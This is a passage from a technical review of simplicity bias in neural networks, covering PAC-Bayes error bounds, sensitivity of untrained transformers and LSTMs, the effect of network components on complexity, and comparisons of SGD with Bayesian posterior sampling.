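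The architectures differ in which labellings rank high. Mingard, Ridout and their co-workers compared these rankings for a fully connected, a convolutional and a residual network on the same CIFAR-10 images, and found differences much larger than sampling noise. After training, residual networks beat fully connected ones on CIFAR-10 by tens of percentage points. The different rankings might explain this gap, but the 1/rank law cannot, because both kinds of network follow it.

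### Flatter priors

A departure from the law can be more informative than agreement with it. Suppose a function's probability is proportional to 1/rank^α. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Bounds on learning with power-law priors*, Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues argue that a Bayesian learner fails to generalise if α is below 1 and can learn only a limited number of functions if α is above 1. They conclude that only a 1/rank prior allows successful learning in networks that can express every function.

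The case of α = 1/2 shows why a flat prior is a problem. Give the prior the best possible order, with the true labelling first, then those that differ from it on one input, then those that differ on two, and so on. Let the learner see the correct labels of half the inputs. Among the labellings that fit, those close to the truth are individually more probable, but those further away are more numerous. The team's theorem gives the error ε on the other half at which these effects balance when the number of inputs is very large. In this case the condition is

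(1/ε − 1)² = 2/ε − 1

and the solution is ε = 1/(2 + √2), or about 29 per cent. Even a prior that puts the right answer first and the nearly right answers next leaves the learner wrong on 29 per cent of the unseen inputs. With the same order and α = 1 or more, the error goes to zero. But a bad order ruins learning at any α, as the prior that ignored the images showed, so α = 1 is at best a necessary condition.

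The team tested a fully connected tanh network with ten layers of 1,024 units on MNIST digits sorted into two classes. They produced flatter priors by increasing the size of the initial weights, which pushes the network into the chaotic regime. Test accuracy fell as α fell, and the measured errors lay between the theoretical lower bound and an upper bound.

The results agree with the upper bound partly because the team fitted the bound to one of the networks. Calculating the bound requires the rank of the true labelling of 10,000 images, which nobody can measure. The team assumed that the bound was exact at σ_w = 1, which gave a rank of about 2^278, and used that rank for all the other networks. Larger weights also weaken the correlations between a network's outputs on different images, so they may change the order of the labellings as well as the slope of the prior. The experiment shows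 that a flatter prior and worse accuracy occur together in this network, but it does not show that the slope is the cause.

### An error bound from the prior

A rank plot leaves out the real labels, which matter most, but PAC-Bayes theory takes them into account. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC bound guarantees that, except with some small probability, a learner's error on new data is below a stated value. David McAllester introduced the PAC-Bayes versions in the late 1990s. As Mingard and colleagues explain, his simplest bound reduces to the standard textbook one when all functions have the same prior probability, and can be much tighter when the prior favours the right functions.

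Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a later form of the bound to neural networks:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The terms are:

- ε is the expected error on new inputs when someone draws a function at random from the Bayesian posterior.
- U is the set of functions that fit every training example, and P(U) is their total prior probability, written P(S) in the definition of the posterior. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood.
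- m is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from the same source as the new inputs.
- δ is the probability of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

The left-hand side is close to ε when ε is small. The bound also assumes that the labels contain no noise, so that some function the network can express is right on every input.

The formula is based on the probability, (1 − ε)^m, that a function with error ε fits m random examples. Functions with error of at least ε that still fit the training set therefore have, on average, a combined prior probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. If P(U) is much larger than that, nearly all of the probability in U must belong to functions with error below ε, and a random draw from U will almost certainly produce one of them. The term ln(2m/δ) covers unlucky training sets and some technical steps in the proof.

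With m = 10,000 training images, ln(1/P(U)) = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5, and the right-hand side is 1,014.5/9,999 = 0.1015. The error is then at most 1 − e^−0.1015, or about 9.7 per cent. A value of 1,000 for ln(1/P(U)) means that a random network fits the training set with a probability of about 10^−434. A network that assigned labels by coin flips would fit with a much lower probability, 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010. Its ln(1/P(U)) would be 6,931, and its error bound would be about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

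On 10,000 images split equally between two classes, the prior that gave every pair of images the same correlation has an ln(1/P(U)) of about 6,936, so the bound is again about 50 per cent. Unlike the rank plot, the bound distinguishes this prior from a useful one.

P(U) measures how well the prior matches the labels, whatever the reason for the match, and does not measure simplicity directly. A small error bound is therefore evidence that an architecture's biases suit a dataset, but only indirect evidence that they do so because the architecture favours simple functions and the labelling is simple. The indirect evidence comes from an experiment with random labels. As Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the true labels with random ones, which makes the labelling more complex, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, and both the bound and the measured error rose.

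### The first results

The group calculated the bound for a four-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with one hidden layer, each trained on 10,000 images. They turned every dataset into a two-class problem by merging the first five classes into one class and the last five into the other. The last column below gives the approximate value of ln(1/P(U)) implied by their bounds, assuming δ = 0.01, though the choice of δ hardly affects the result.

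| Network and dataset | Test error | Bound | Implied ln(1/P(U)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 1,400 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1,800 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 1,900 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% | 2,100 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 6,600 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% | 7,300 |

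The bound ranks the three datasets correctly by difficulty. It is also far below 50 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the prior can account for much of the generalisation on these two.

On CIFAR-10, however, the convolutional network's bound is barely better than guessing. The fully connected network's implied value is 7,300, compared with 6,931 for coin flips, so by this calculation its prior gives the true labels a lower probability than coin flips would. Yet the trained network labels about two-thirds of new images correctly. Either the approximations are poor in this case, or P(U) leaves out much of what makes the network generalise.

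The size of the random weights also affects the bound. The table's figures for the fully connected network use σ_w = 10. With a variance of 1, its bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, although networks make fewer errors on MNIST. When the researchers measured the spread of the weights after training, it was about ten times smaller than they had assumed, and using the measured values raised the bounds above 50 per cent even for correct labels. They suggest that SGD may be biased toward better solutions than random sampling would find.

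### Nineteen architectures and five datasets

Two years later, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) reported a much larger test in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, with more than 1,000 experiments. They trained 19 architectures on five image datasets, using several training set sizes for most of the 95 combinations. The architectures included simple fully connected and convolutional networks, as well as standard image classifiers such as ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and KMNIST (old Japanese characters). Valle-Pérez and Louis again merged the classes into two and trained every network until it fitted all its examples. This time they calculated the prior from the same weight distribution they used to initialize the networks.

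The covariance matrix has no simple formula for the more complicated architectures, so they estimated it from the outputs of random networks, sampling one network for every ten training images. They then estimated P(U) from the matrix using an approximation called expectation propagation.

They mainly required the bound to move in the right direction when the data or the network changed. Many older bounds fail this test. In their review, Valle-Pérez and Louis found that all published bounds based on margins, which measure how confidently a network classifies its examples, were above 100 per cent for deep networks, and some rose as the training set grew.

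**Datasets.** With 10,000 training images, the new bound rose with the share of random labels and ranked CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST correctly. When the training set was large enough, the bound usually predicted which datasets would be easier across all architectures.

**Size of the training set.** In most combinations the error fell roughly as m^−β, where the exponent β depended mainly on the dataset and much less on the architecture. The bound fell in a similar way, and its exponents correlated well with the measured ones over all 95 combinations but differed somewhat in value. Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute most of the difference to expectation propagation. The bound also predicted the fully connected network's unusual exponents on MNIST and KMNIST, for reasons they could not explain, and its sudden drop in error on EMNIST between 4,000 and 15,000 images. For other architectures,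 the bound did not usually match such fine detail. On CIFAR-10 the measured errors did not follow a clean power law when training used batches of 32 images, but came closer to one with batches of 256.

**Architecture.** Many convolutional networks contain pooling steps, which combine neighbouring values into one by taking their average or maximum. On 1,000 KMNIST images, the error was lowest with average pooling, higher with maximum pooling and highest with no pooling, and the bound gave the same order. The bound also changed in line with the error as the researchers added layers to a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. With 15,000 training images, the bounds of the standard classifiers correlated clearly with their test errors on each of the five datasets.

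The comparison of standard classifiers is the closest to ordinary practice but the hardest to interpret, because the networks differed little in error. Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining mismatches came from the approximations or from a real difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling. The bound predicts that CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, but it is less reliable for predicting which of two good architectures will have lower error.

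### Why the bound is too high, and by how much

Except for its small correction terms, the bound is an average over the whole course of learning. Imagine that the learner gets the training examples one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it. P(U) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels. If e_i is the probability of a wrong prediction on example i, after learning from the earlier ones, then

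ln(1/P(U)) = −Σ ln(1 − e_i)

When the errors are small, this is close to the sum of the e_i. Dividing by m gives the average error over all m examples, including the early ones when the learner had seen almost nothing, but only the final error matters.

Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the error falls as m^−β, with β between 0 and 1, the bound falls with the same exponent when m is large. If the error does not vary too much between examples and training sets, the ratio of bound to error approaches 1/(1 − β). In the earlier results for the convolutional network, the bound was 5.8 times the error on MNIST, 2.5 times on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 times on CIFAR-10. These ratios correspond to exponents of about 0.83, 0.59 and 0.34. The bound is loosest on the easiest dataset because the error falls fastest there, so the poor early predictions count for more relative to the final error.

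It also means that P(U) can rank two learners wrongly. A network that starts badly and improves quickly may have a lower P(U) than one that starts well and improves slowly, even if it ends with a lower error. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher marginal likelihood can give a stronger formal guarantee, but argues that the leading PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to either the marginal likelihood or generalisation. Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that the marginal-likelihood bound works "remarkably well" for deep networks. The image experiments support that verdict for broad trends, such as the effects of random labels and larger training sets, but not the use of P(U) alone to decide which of two similar networks is better.

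In its current form, the bound cannot show how error depends on width, because the Gaussian process limit makes every layer infinitely wide. It is also the same for every optimiser, batch size and learning rate, because the calculation does not include them. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which in practice limits the method to about 100,000 examples. The tests cover only two-class problems.

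### What the bound assumes about training

The guarantee applies to functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior, but people don't train image classifiers by sampling from that posterior. To apply the guarantee to real networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". The zero-error region is the set of all weights that fit the training data. Under this assumption, the probability that SGD finds a function f when trained on S, P_SGD(f|S), is close to the function's posterior probability, P_B(f|S).

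Valle-Pérez and Louis showed that a much weaker assumption is enough. Their version of the bound covers the error of a single function instead of an average, and holds for all but a fraction γ of the posterior:

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(U)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1)

The bound depends on γ only through its logarithm, so making γ extremely small raises the bound only slightly. In the worked case with 10,000 images, the bound is 9.7 per cent for γ = 0.01 and 10.5 per cent for γ = e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. Even if SGD finds some functions up to 10^40 times as often as the posterior would, the probability that it ends at a function with an error above 10.5 per cent is less than one in 2,000.

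That tolerance makes the bound more believable for trained networks, since training need not closely resemble random sampling. But it also means that an optimiser could change the probabilities of individual functions by dozens of orders of magnitude and still satisfy the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis take the bound's good predictions as support for the idea that SGD samples functions with nearly Bayesian probabilities, but only a direct comparison of SGD's distribution with the Bayesian one can test that idea.

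## Untrained transformers and the parts that create the bias

Language models are transformers, so results on image networks do not establish what an untrained language model computes. Transformers also follow the 1/rank law, but that is weak evidence of simplicity. Researchers can rarely compress a function's full list of outputs when its inputs are sequences, because there are about 10^12 sequences of just 40 bits. Most studies of untrained transformers therefore measure sensitivity, which researchers can estimate from a sample of inputs.

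### Sensitivity

For a function f of n bits with two possible outputs, sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when someone picks a random input and flips one random bit of it:

S(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_x (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x) ≠ f(x^(i))]

The first sum runs over all inputs x and the second over the n positions, and x^(i) is x with bit i flipped. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0. A function picked at random from all possible functions has a sensitivity close to 1/2, because its outputs on two neighbouring inputs are independent and differ with probability 1/2. Parity has the maximum sensitivity, 1, because flipping any bit changes the output.

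If a function depends on only k of the n bits, flipping the others never changes its output, so its sensitivity is at most k/n. The parity of k chosen bits, called a sparse parity, reaches that limit. With n = 40 and k = 4, its sensitivity is 0.1.

Parity is simple by program length, because a one-line program computes it, but complex by sensitivity. A network could therefore favour short programs and still look complex when measured by sensitivity. Researchers are still debating which measure to use. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes replacing sensitivity with noise stability, which is how little a function's output changes when random noise is applied across the whole input.

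### Random transformers and random LSTMs

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) made the main comparison of untrained sequence models in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in their state. Most inputs were 20-bit strings. For each configuration, they drew between 75 and 1,000 random networks and estimated the sensitivity of each from 10,000 strings.

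Under two of the weight distributions tested, uniform between −10 and 10 and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the transformers clustered at very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs spread much higher, though still below the 1/2 expected of random functions. Adding layers raised the sensitivity of both architectures, but even 12-layer transformers stayed well below single-layer recurrent networks. Transformers became less sensitive with greater width or longer strings, while the LSTMs showed no comparable drop, even with strings of 200 bits.

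The gap shrank with Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme for setting weights before training. It gives each weight a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the width of the network. Both architectures then had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. At a width of 256 the Xavier standard deviation is 1/16, so the Gaussian experiment used weights 160 times as large. The large difference between the architectures therefore appeared with weights much larger than those used to start training. At realistic scales, the better-supported finding is that both kinds of network start with a bias toward low sensitivity.

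Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for parity itself among random networks with five-bit inputs. Among ten million small LSTMs with uniform weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity. That is roughly 140,000 times as often as if all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) functions of five bits were equally likely. None of the ten million transformers they sampled computed it. If simplicity is measured by program length, the LSTMs' preference for parity is a simplicity bias that the transformers lack. The claim that transformers are more biased toward simplicity than recurrent networks thus depends on equating simplicity with low sensitivity.

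### What the two architectures learn

The group next trained both architectures on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they fitted every label. The chance that the set contains even one pair of strings differing in just one bit is about 1 in 55,000, so the data contain practically no information about how flipping one bit should affect the label. The trained networks' sensitivity must therefore come from the architecture and the training method. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers ended much lower than the LSTMs.

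Transformers and LSTMs differed more sharply on real patterns. On the parity of 4 bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples, transformers labelled new strings correctly, while LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but did no better than chance on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs succeeded easily, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

One experiment combined both rules in the same dataset. The strings had 30 bits, and the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of the whole string or of four chosen bits. The LSTMs reached 100 per cent training accuracy but learned only the full parity, with chance accuracy on new examples of the sparse one. The transformers learned only the sparse parity. Their training accuracy settled at about 75 per cent, as expected from a network that is right on half of the examples and at chance on the rest.

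Transformers also learned the sparse parity when some training labels were wrong. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, their training accuracy levelled off at 90 per cent while their accuracy on clean new strings reached 100 per cent. They had learned the rule without fitting the errors, though some began to memorise the errors after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted the errors, and their accuracy on new strings stayed at chance. The same contrast appeared on ten random functions that each depended on 5 of 50 bits, again with 10 per cent noise.

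Bhattamishra and colleagues say the low-sensitivity prior may be related to the transformers' success on sparse functions, but they don't regard it as a direct explanation. Their results on sparse parities support this caution. There are only 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits out of 40, so about 17 labels contain enough information to identify the right choice. Yet the transformers learned the function from 2,500 examples and overfitted in every run with 1,000. Either the prior gives sparse parities little weight or the search has trouble finding them. The optimiser also mattered. Neither architecture learned its parity task well with plain SGD, and the successes came with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

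Two further results went against the group's hypothesis. When they padded the strings with irrelevant symbols to vary the length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well. On two collections of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the trained transformers were no less sensitive than the LSTMs. The transformers' advantage on fixed-length bit strings may therefore not extend to text.

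### Why sensitive functions take up so little weight space

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the low sensitivity to the way a transformer combines information. A transformer can compute parity with suitable weights, but parity is still difficult because almost any small change to those weights destroys the function.

Attention averages over all n positions, so when no position dominates, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must reverse its output in response to this tiny change, whichever bit is flipped. Very large weights can provide some of the magnification this requires. The rest has to come from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each internal vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero greatly magnifies small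 differences.

Hahn and Rofin proved a bound on how much magnification a function needs. In a transformer with H attention heads (the parallel averages within a layer),

C × E[B²] ≥ nS(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

B measures the magnification by layer normalisation, and C is a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. For parity, S(f) = 1 and the first term is √(n / log n), which rises from about 5 at n = 100 to about 33 at n = 10,000. For a function that copies one bit, nS(f) = 1 and the term shrinks as n grows. A transformer therefore needs larger weights or more magnification to compute parity on longer inputs, but not to copy one bit.

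Magnification has a price, because a small random change to the weights moves the internal vectors away from the point where their standard deviation is almost zero. Let D be the average squared change in the output when every input is equally likely and the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction. For a transformer with outputs of +1 and −1,

lim (ρ→0) lim inf (n→∞) D ≥ lim inf (n→∞) S(f) − (a term that is tiny for wide networks)

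The order of the limits matters. Any fixed change to the weights, however small, causes error on long enough inputs. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every input. For the copying function, the right-hand side is zero, so the theorem predicts no fragility.

If nearly every neighbour of a sensitive transformer in weight space is much less sensitive, sensitive transformers can fill only a small volume of that space, and random draws will seldom produce one. Hahn and Rofin explain the low sensitivity of random transformers this way, and their explanation fits the finding that sensitivity fell as the strings got longer. LSTMs presumably avoid this problem because, as recurrent networks, they carry a state from bit to bit and do not have to extract each bit from an average.

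Their experiments agree with the theorem at short lengths. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. The effect grew steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean. In another test, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and then used them to label all 1,024. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the original random ones, and the difference was larger when the training set was smaller.

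The difficulty disappears when the transformer outputs intermediate results. If it outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. The sensitivity of a step then no longer grows with the length of the string, and networks trained this way stayed robust on strings of about 300 bits. The prior over single-step functions is therefore a poor predictor of what a model can do in many steps.

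The theorem has limits that matter for language models. It covers infinitely long inputs, functions with a single output, and encoders, in which every position can use information from every other. Language models are usually decoders, in which each position uses information only from earlier ones. The theorem also does not show which of the many low-sensitivity functions a random transformer favours.

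### Which components make a random network simple

A different approach is to change one part of a network at a time and see what random weights produce. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) did this mainly with fully connected networks that take two continuous inputs and give one output. It evaluated each random network on a 64 × 64 grid, which turns the function into a greyscale picture, and a smooth picture means the function is simple.

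They measured complexity in three ways. The first breaks the picture into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by strength:

C(f) = Σ_k |f̃(k)| ‖k‖ / Σ_k |f̃(k)|

Here f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The second measure does the same with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. The third measure rounds the outputs to ten levels and applies Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely across architectures.

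| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| tanh, sine and bell-shaped activations | rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections | keep complexity near its lowest level at any depth |
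| Multiplying internal signals together | raises complexity, even with ReLU |
| Width | no effect |

ReLU is a special case because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Scaling up all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms therefore makes the picture brighter without changing its pattern. In a tanh network, large weights lead to the chaotic regime, where the picture breaks up into many small pieces. Residual connections keep complexity low because they let a signal bypass most of the nonlinear steps.

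The group also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its weights directly set the strengths and phases of a fixed collection of waves, so random weights favour no frequency and the output, plotted as an image, looks like static. Gradient descent could train this network to fit its examples perfectly, but its output everywhere else looked random. Fitting the data by gradient descent was therefore not enough for generalisation when the architecture had no bias.

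In ordinary networks, the choice of components still mattered after training. One task was to decide whether a sum of integers, taken modulo M, fell in the lower half of the range. ReLU networks generalised only on the version whose answers alternated most slowly. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers scaled up the inputs to each activation, and the best scale was larger for versions with faster alternation. Some activations did not work at any scale, so matching the task's level of complexity helps but is not enough.

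In another experiment, researchers trained the networks to reproduce a photograph, then shuffled the weights within each layer. ReLU networks produced simple pictures again. Tanh and sine networks kept some of their complexity, because part of it came from the size of the weights, which shuffling preserves. In a ReLU network, a complex function requires a precise arrangement of weights, which gradient descent can find but a random draw almost never will.

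### How far this conflicts with the argument from size

Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. They argue that each architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which depends on its components, and that researchers have settled on components that make this level low because low complexity suits most data.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that a network's size should hardly affect the bias, because the complexity bound depends on the architecture only through its constants. The two accounts agree on the effect of width, and on the effect of depth in ReLU networks and networks with residual connections. They disagree about depth in plain tanh networks, where each extra layer can raise the complexity. The bound is compatible with either result, so finding out whether a new architecture has the bias requires measuring it, or at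 least knowing how its components behave.

*Neural Redshift* also goes beyond its evidence when it proposes that nearly all random networks of a given architecture have about the same complexity. Its own ReLU networks did, but under the Zipf formula, about half of random seven-input ReLU networks compute functions from the upper half of the complexity range. The difference probably comes from the inputs. Neighbouring points on a 64 × 64 grid are close together, so any smooth function looks simple there. Flipping one of seven bits is a large change in the input, and a smooth function can change its output at every flip. "Low complexity" in the two-input experiments therefore means something closer to smoothness than to a short program.

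For transformers, the table's least certain entry is the multiplication of internal signals. Teney and colleagues suggest that attention, which multiplies signals in this way, pushes transformers toward complexity, while GELU, layer normalisation and residual connections counteract it. However, their component tests used multiplicative gates in fully connected networks and did not isolate attention. In Hahn and Rofin's analysis, attention has the opposite effect, because averaging over many positions hides the influence of each one. Layer normalisation keeps complexity steady in the two-input networks, but a transformer also cannot compute parity without it.

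### Sequences from untrained language models

A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) asked whether untrained models generate simple texts. They used three sizes of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They restricted its output to two arbitrary tokens, so that each text was a string of bits, and defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. By this measure, 0000… has complexity 1 and 0101… has complexity 2.

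With strings of ten bits, a million per model, the simpler strings came up more often. Untrained models could also predict the next bit of a simple string better than chance. The group then generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits from each model. Strings of fair coin flips have an average complexity of 98.36 on this scale. (The average is below 100 because the end of a random string often matches its beginning by chance.)

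| GPT-2 model | Approximate number of weights | Mean complexity, untrained | Mean complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 124 million | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 355 million | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 774 million | 98.00 | 46.34 |

As Goldblum and colleagues report, the untrained models differ from coin flips with very high statistical confidence, but the difference is just 0.36 on a scale of 100 and is detectable only because the sample is so large. Training lowers the average by a further 37 to 52, so nearly all of a trained GPT-2's preference for repetitive strings comes from its training, at least on this measure. Even the small initial effect may arise simply because a model that slightly favours one of the two tokens produces more chance matches. A sixfold increase in the number of weights left the untrained figures unchanged, which supports one part of the argument from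 size.

*Neural Redshift* reports a more visible effect in the same model. Teney and colleagues gave an untrained 12-layer GPT-2 one random token, let it generate 100 more, and repeated this 1,000 times with new weights. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler. Replacing it with tanh, sine or SELU made them more complex, as did a larger scaling factor in layer normalisation. Most of these changes had similar effects in the two-input networks, which is good evidence that a transformer's components influence what it does before training.

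The two groups generated text differently, which probably explains why one effect looks so much larger. *Neural Redshift* always took the most probable token. If the same token is even slightly more probable at every step, this rule picks it every time, and the result compresses extremely well. Goldblum and colleagues' averages are very close to those of coin flips, which suggests that an untrained GPT-2 gives its two tokens almost equal probabilities. A compressible sequence therefore shows that the model's top choice is stable from step to step, which is a weaker property than a strong preference for simple text.

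Trained models are strongly biased toward simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-2's larger successor, integer sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from i × (i + 2). The average probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of its formula, and the largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than the smaller versions did. But GPT-3 was trained on human text, which contains many more simple sequences than complicated ones, so the experiment cannot separate the architecture's bias from the bias of the data.

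### Larger and more modern transformers

The largest untrained transformer in this literature has 1.2 billion weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed it 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the token it ranked first after each. If it had picked uniformly from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the most frequent token would have come up about four times. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, one random setting of the weights produced the same token 10.2 per cent of the time (about 1,020 times). A 12-layer version of the same GPT-2 design reached at most 6.75 per cent. The bias grew with sequence length, and the most frequent token changed with the random weights.

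The group found the cause by taking the network apart. GELU and ReLU outputs are positive on average, so they push the internal vectors for unrelated inputs in a shared direction. In a simplified ReLU layer, two unrelated inputs come out with a cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Attention then averages T such vectors. The shared part survives the averaging while the individual parts largely cancel, which gives a similarity of

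T / (T + π − 1)

or 0.98 for T = 128. Attention alone creates no shared direction. In full 12-layer networks, with the residual connections that soften the effect, the average similarity was near 0 with attention alone, 0.25 with the fully connected layers alone and 0.46 with both.

This is a bias toward constant functions, which are simple because they give the same answer for every input. This kind of bias helps least with learning, much like the prior that gave every pair of images the same correlation. Li and colleagues measured token preference, not the complexity of the function from texts to tokens, so their result extends the evidence to a larger model only for this narrow form of simplicity.

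Li and colleagues repeated the test on a small 12-layer network with the design of LLaMA-2, a Meta language model from 2023, and its most frequent output token came up in only 0.06 to 0.09 per cent of cases. They treat this as the same phenomenon because most of the values are still statistically significant, but the effect is about a hundred times weaker than in the larger GPT-2 model. A likely reason is that LLaMA-2 multiplies each activation by a second random signal, or gate, that is as often negative as positive, which cancels the shared direction. Many recent language models use the same kind of gate, so this weak result may be the study's most important one for current models. *Neural Redshift* found that such multiplication raises complexity in small networks, which is a second reason to doubt that results on GPT-2 carry over to newer designs.

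Direct measurements of sensitivity cover only small transformers reading short strings of bits. Compressibility tests on untrained language models go up to GPT-2 Large, and only the token-preference test covers models with more than a billion weights. No one seems to have measured how an untrained model's prior depends on complexity for a current design at the scale people now train. Such a measurement would still not show whether training preserves the prior that a network starts with, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the existing transformer results do not determine this either.

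## Trained networks compared with random sampling

If training follows the prior, networks trained from random starts should reach each function about as often as random sampling finds it among networks that fit the same data. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, which defined P_B(f|S) and P_SGD(f|S). They found close agreement on easy image tasks, but weaker agreement when the prior's bias was weaker. Most of this agreement was found in wide, shallow networks.

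### How the comparison works

The group fixed a training set and a test set of at most 100 inputs, each with two possible labels. They drew random initial weights, trained the network until it first classified every training example correctly, and recorded its labels for the test inputs. They repeated this with new initial weights, usually between 10,000 and a million times, and discarded runs that never reached zero training error. The remaining networks all label the training set the same way, so their test labels identify the function each one learned. The fraction of remaining runs that produced a function f is the estimate of P_SGD(f|S).

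The group took the posterior from the Gaussian process limit instead of sampling finite networks. The more exact version treats the two labels as the numbers −1 and +1 and asks what an infinitely wide random network outputs on the test images, given that its outputs on the training images are close to their targets. The answer is a Gaussian distribution with

mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

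Here y lists the training targets. K_SS holds the covariances between outputs on pairs of training images, K_EE holds those for pairs of test images, and K_ES holds those between test and training images. K_SE is the transpose of K_ES. Setting σ² = 0.002 allows the outputs to differ slightly from their targets, as they do in a trained network. Each draw from this distribution gives one output per test image, and the sign of that output is the image's label. The group compared these draws with networks trained on squared error.

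Most practitioners train classifiers with cross-entropy loss rather than squared error. To test this case, the group required only that every training output have the right sign. This condition matches the definition of P_B(f|S), but the resulting posterior cannot be calculated exactly. They estimated the posterior probability of each function that training had found with expectation propagation, the same approximation used in the error bounds for image networks. The squared-error version is the better test because it compares two independent samples and needs no further approximation.

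### Handwritten digits

In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. Over a million training runs, SGD mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the 100 test images on average. A million draws from the Gaussian process gave an average error of 1.61 per cent. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 per cent under the Gaussian process posterior. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability, and for most functions the two estimates of their probability agreed to within a factor of ten.

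Of the 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label 100 images, only about one in 10^25 has three errors or fewer. Any labelling that turned up repeatedly in a million draws was at least 10^24 times as probable as the average one. A learner with no bias toward accurate labellings would almost certainly not have found any with so few errors, and two such learners would have been even less likely to find the same ones.

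The 913 matches are not 913 separate confirmations, however. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, and that some images were far harder than others. If image i has error probability p_i, the probability of a whole labelling is then roughly

P(f|S) ≈ ∏ p_i (over the images f gets wrong) × ∏ (1 − p_i) (over the images it gets right)

Ten hard images can be labelled in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so much of the agreement between the two distributions is agreement about a few difficult digits.

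Methods with similar accuracy can still agree less closely than SGD and random sampling do. The group also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69 per cent, between those of SGD and random sampling. Yet ten million samples missed functions that held 34 per cent of SGD's probability and 22.5 per cent of the posterior's. The kernel therefore matched SGD less well than random sampling did, even though it describes gradient descent. The researchers suspect that the infinitely small steps are the cause, but they have not established this.

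They also used expectation propagation to estimate the probabilities of labellings with 0 to 100 errors. The average probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors, and labellings with more errors had higher critical sample ratios. This supports the claim that simple functions suit MNIST. However, they had to train a network to reproduce each labelling before they could measure its ratio, so the result depends partly on how training leads the network to classify inputs between the images.

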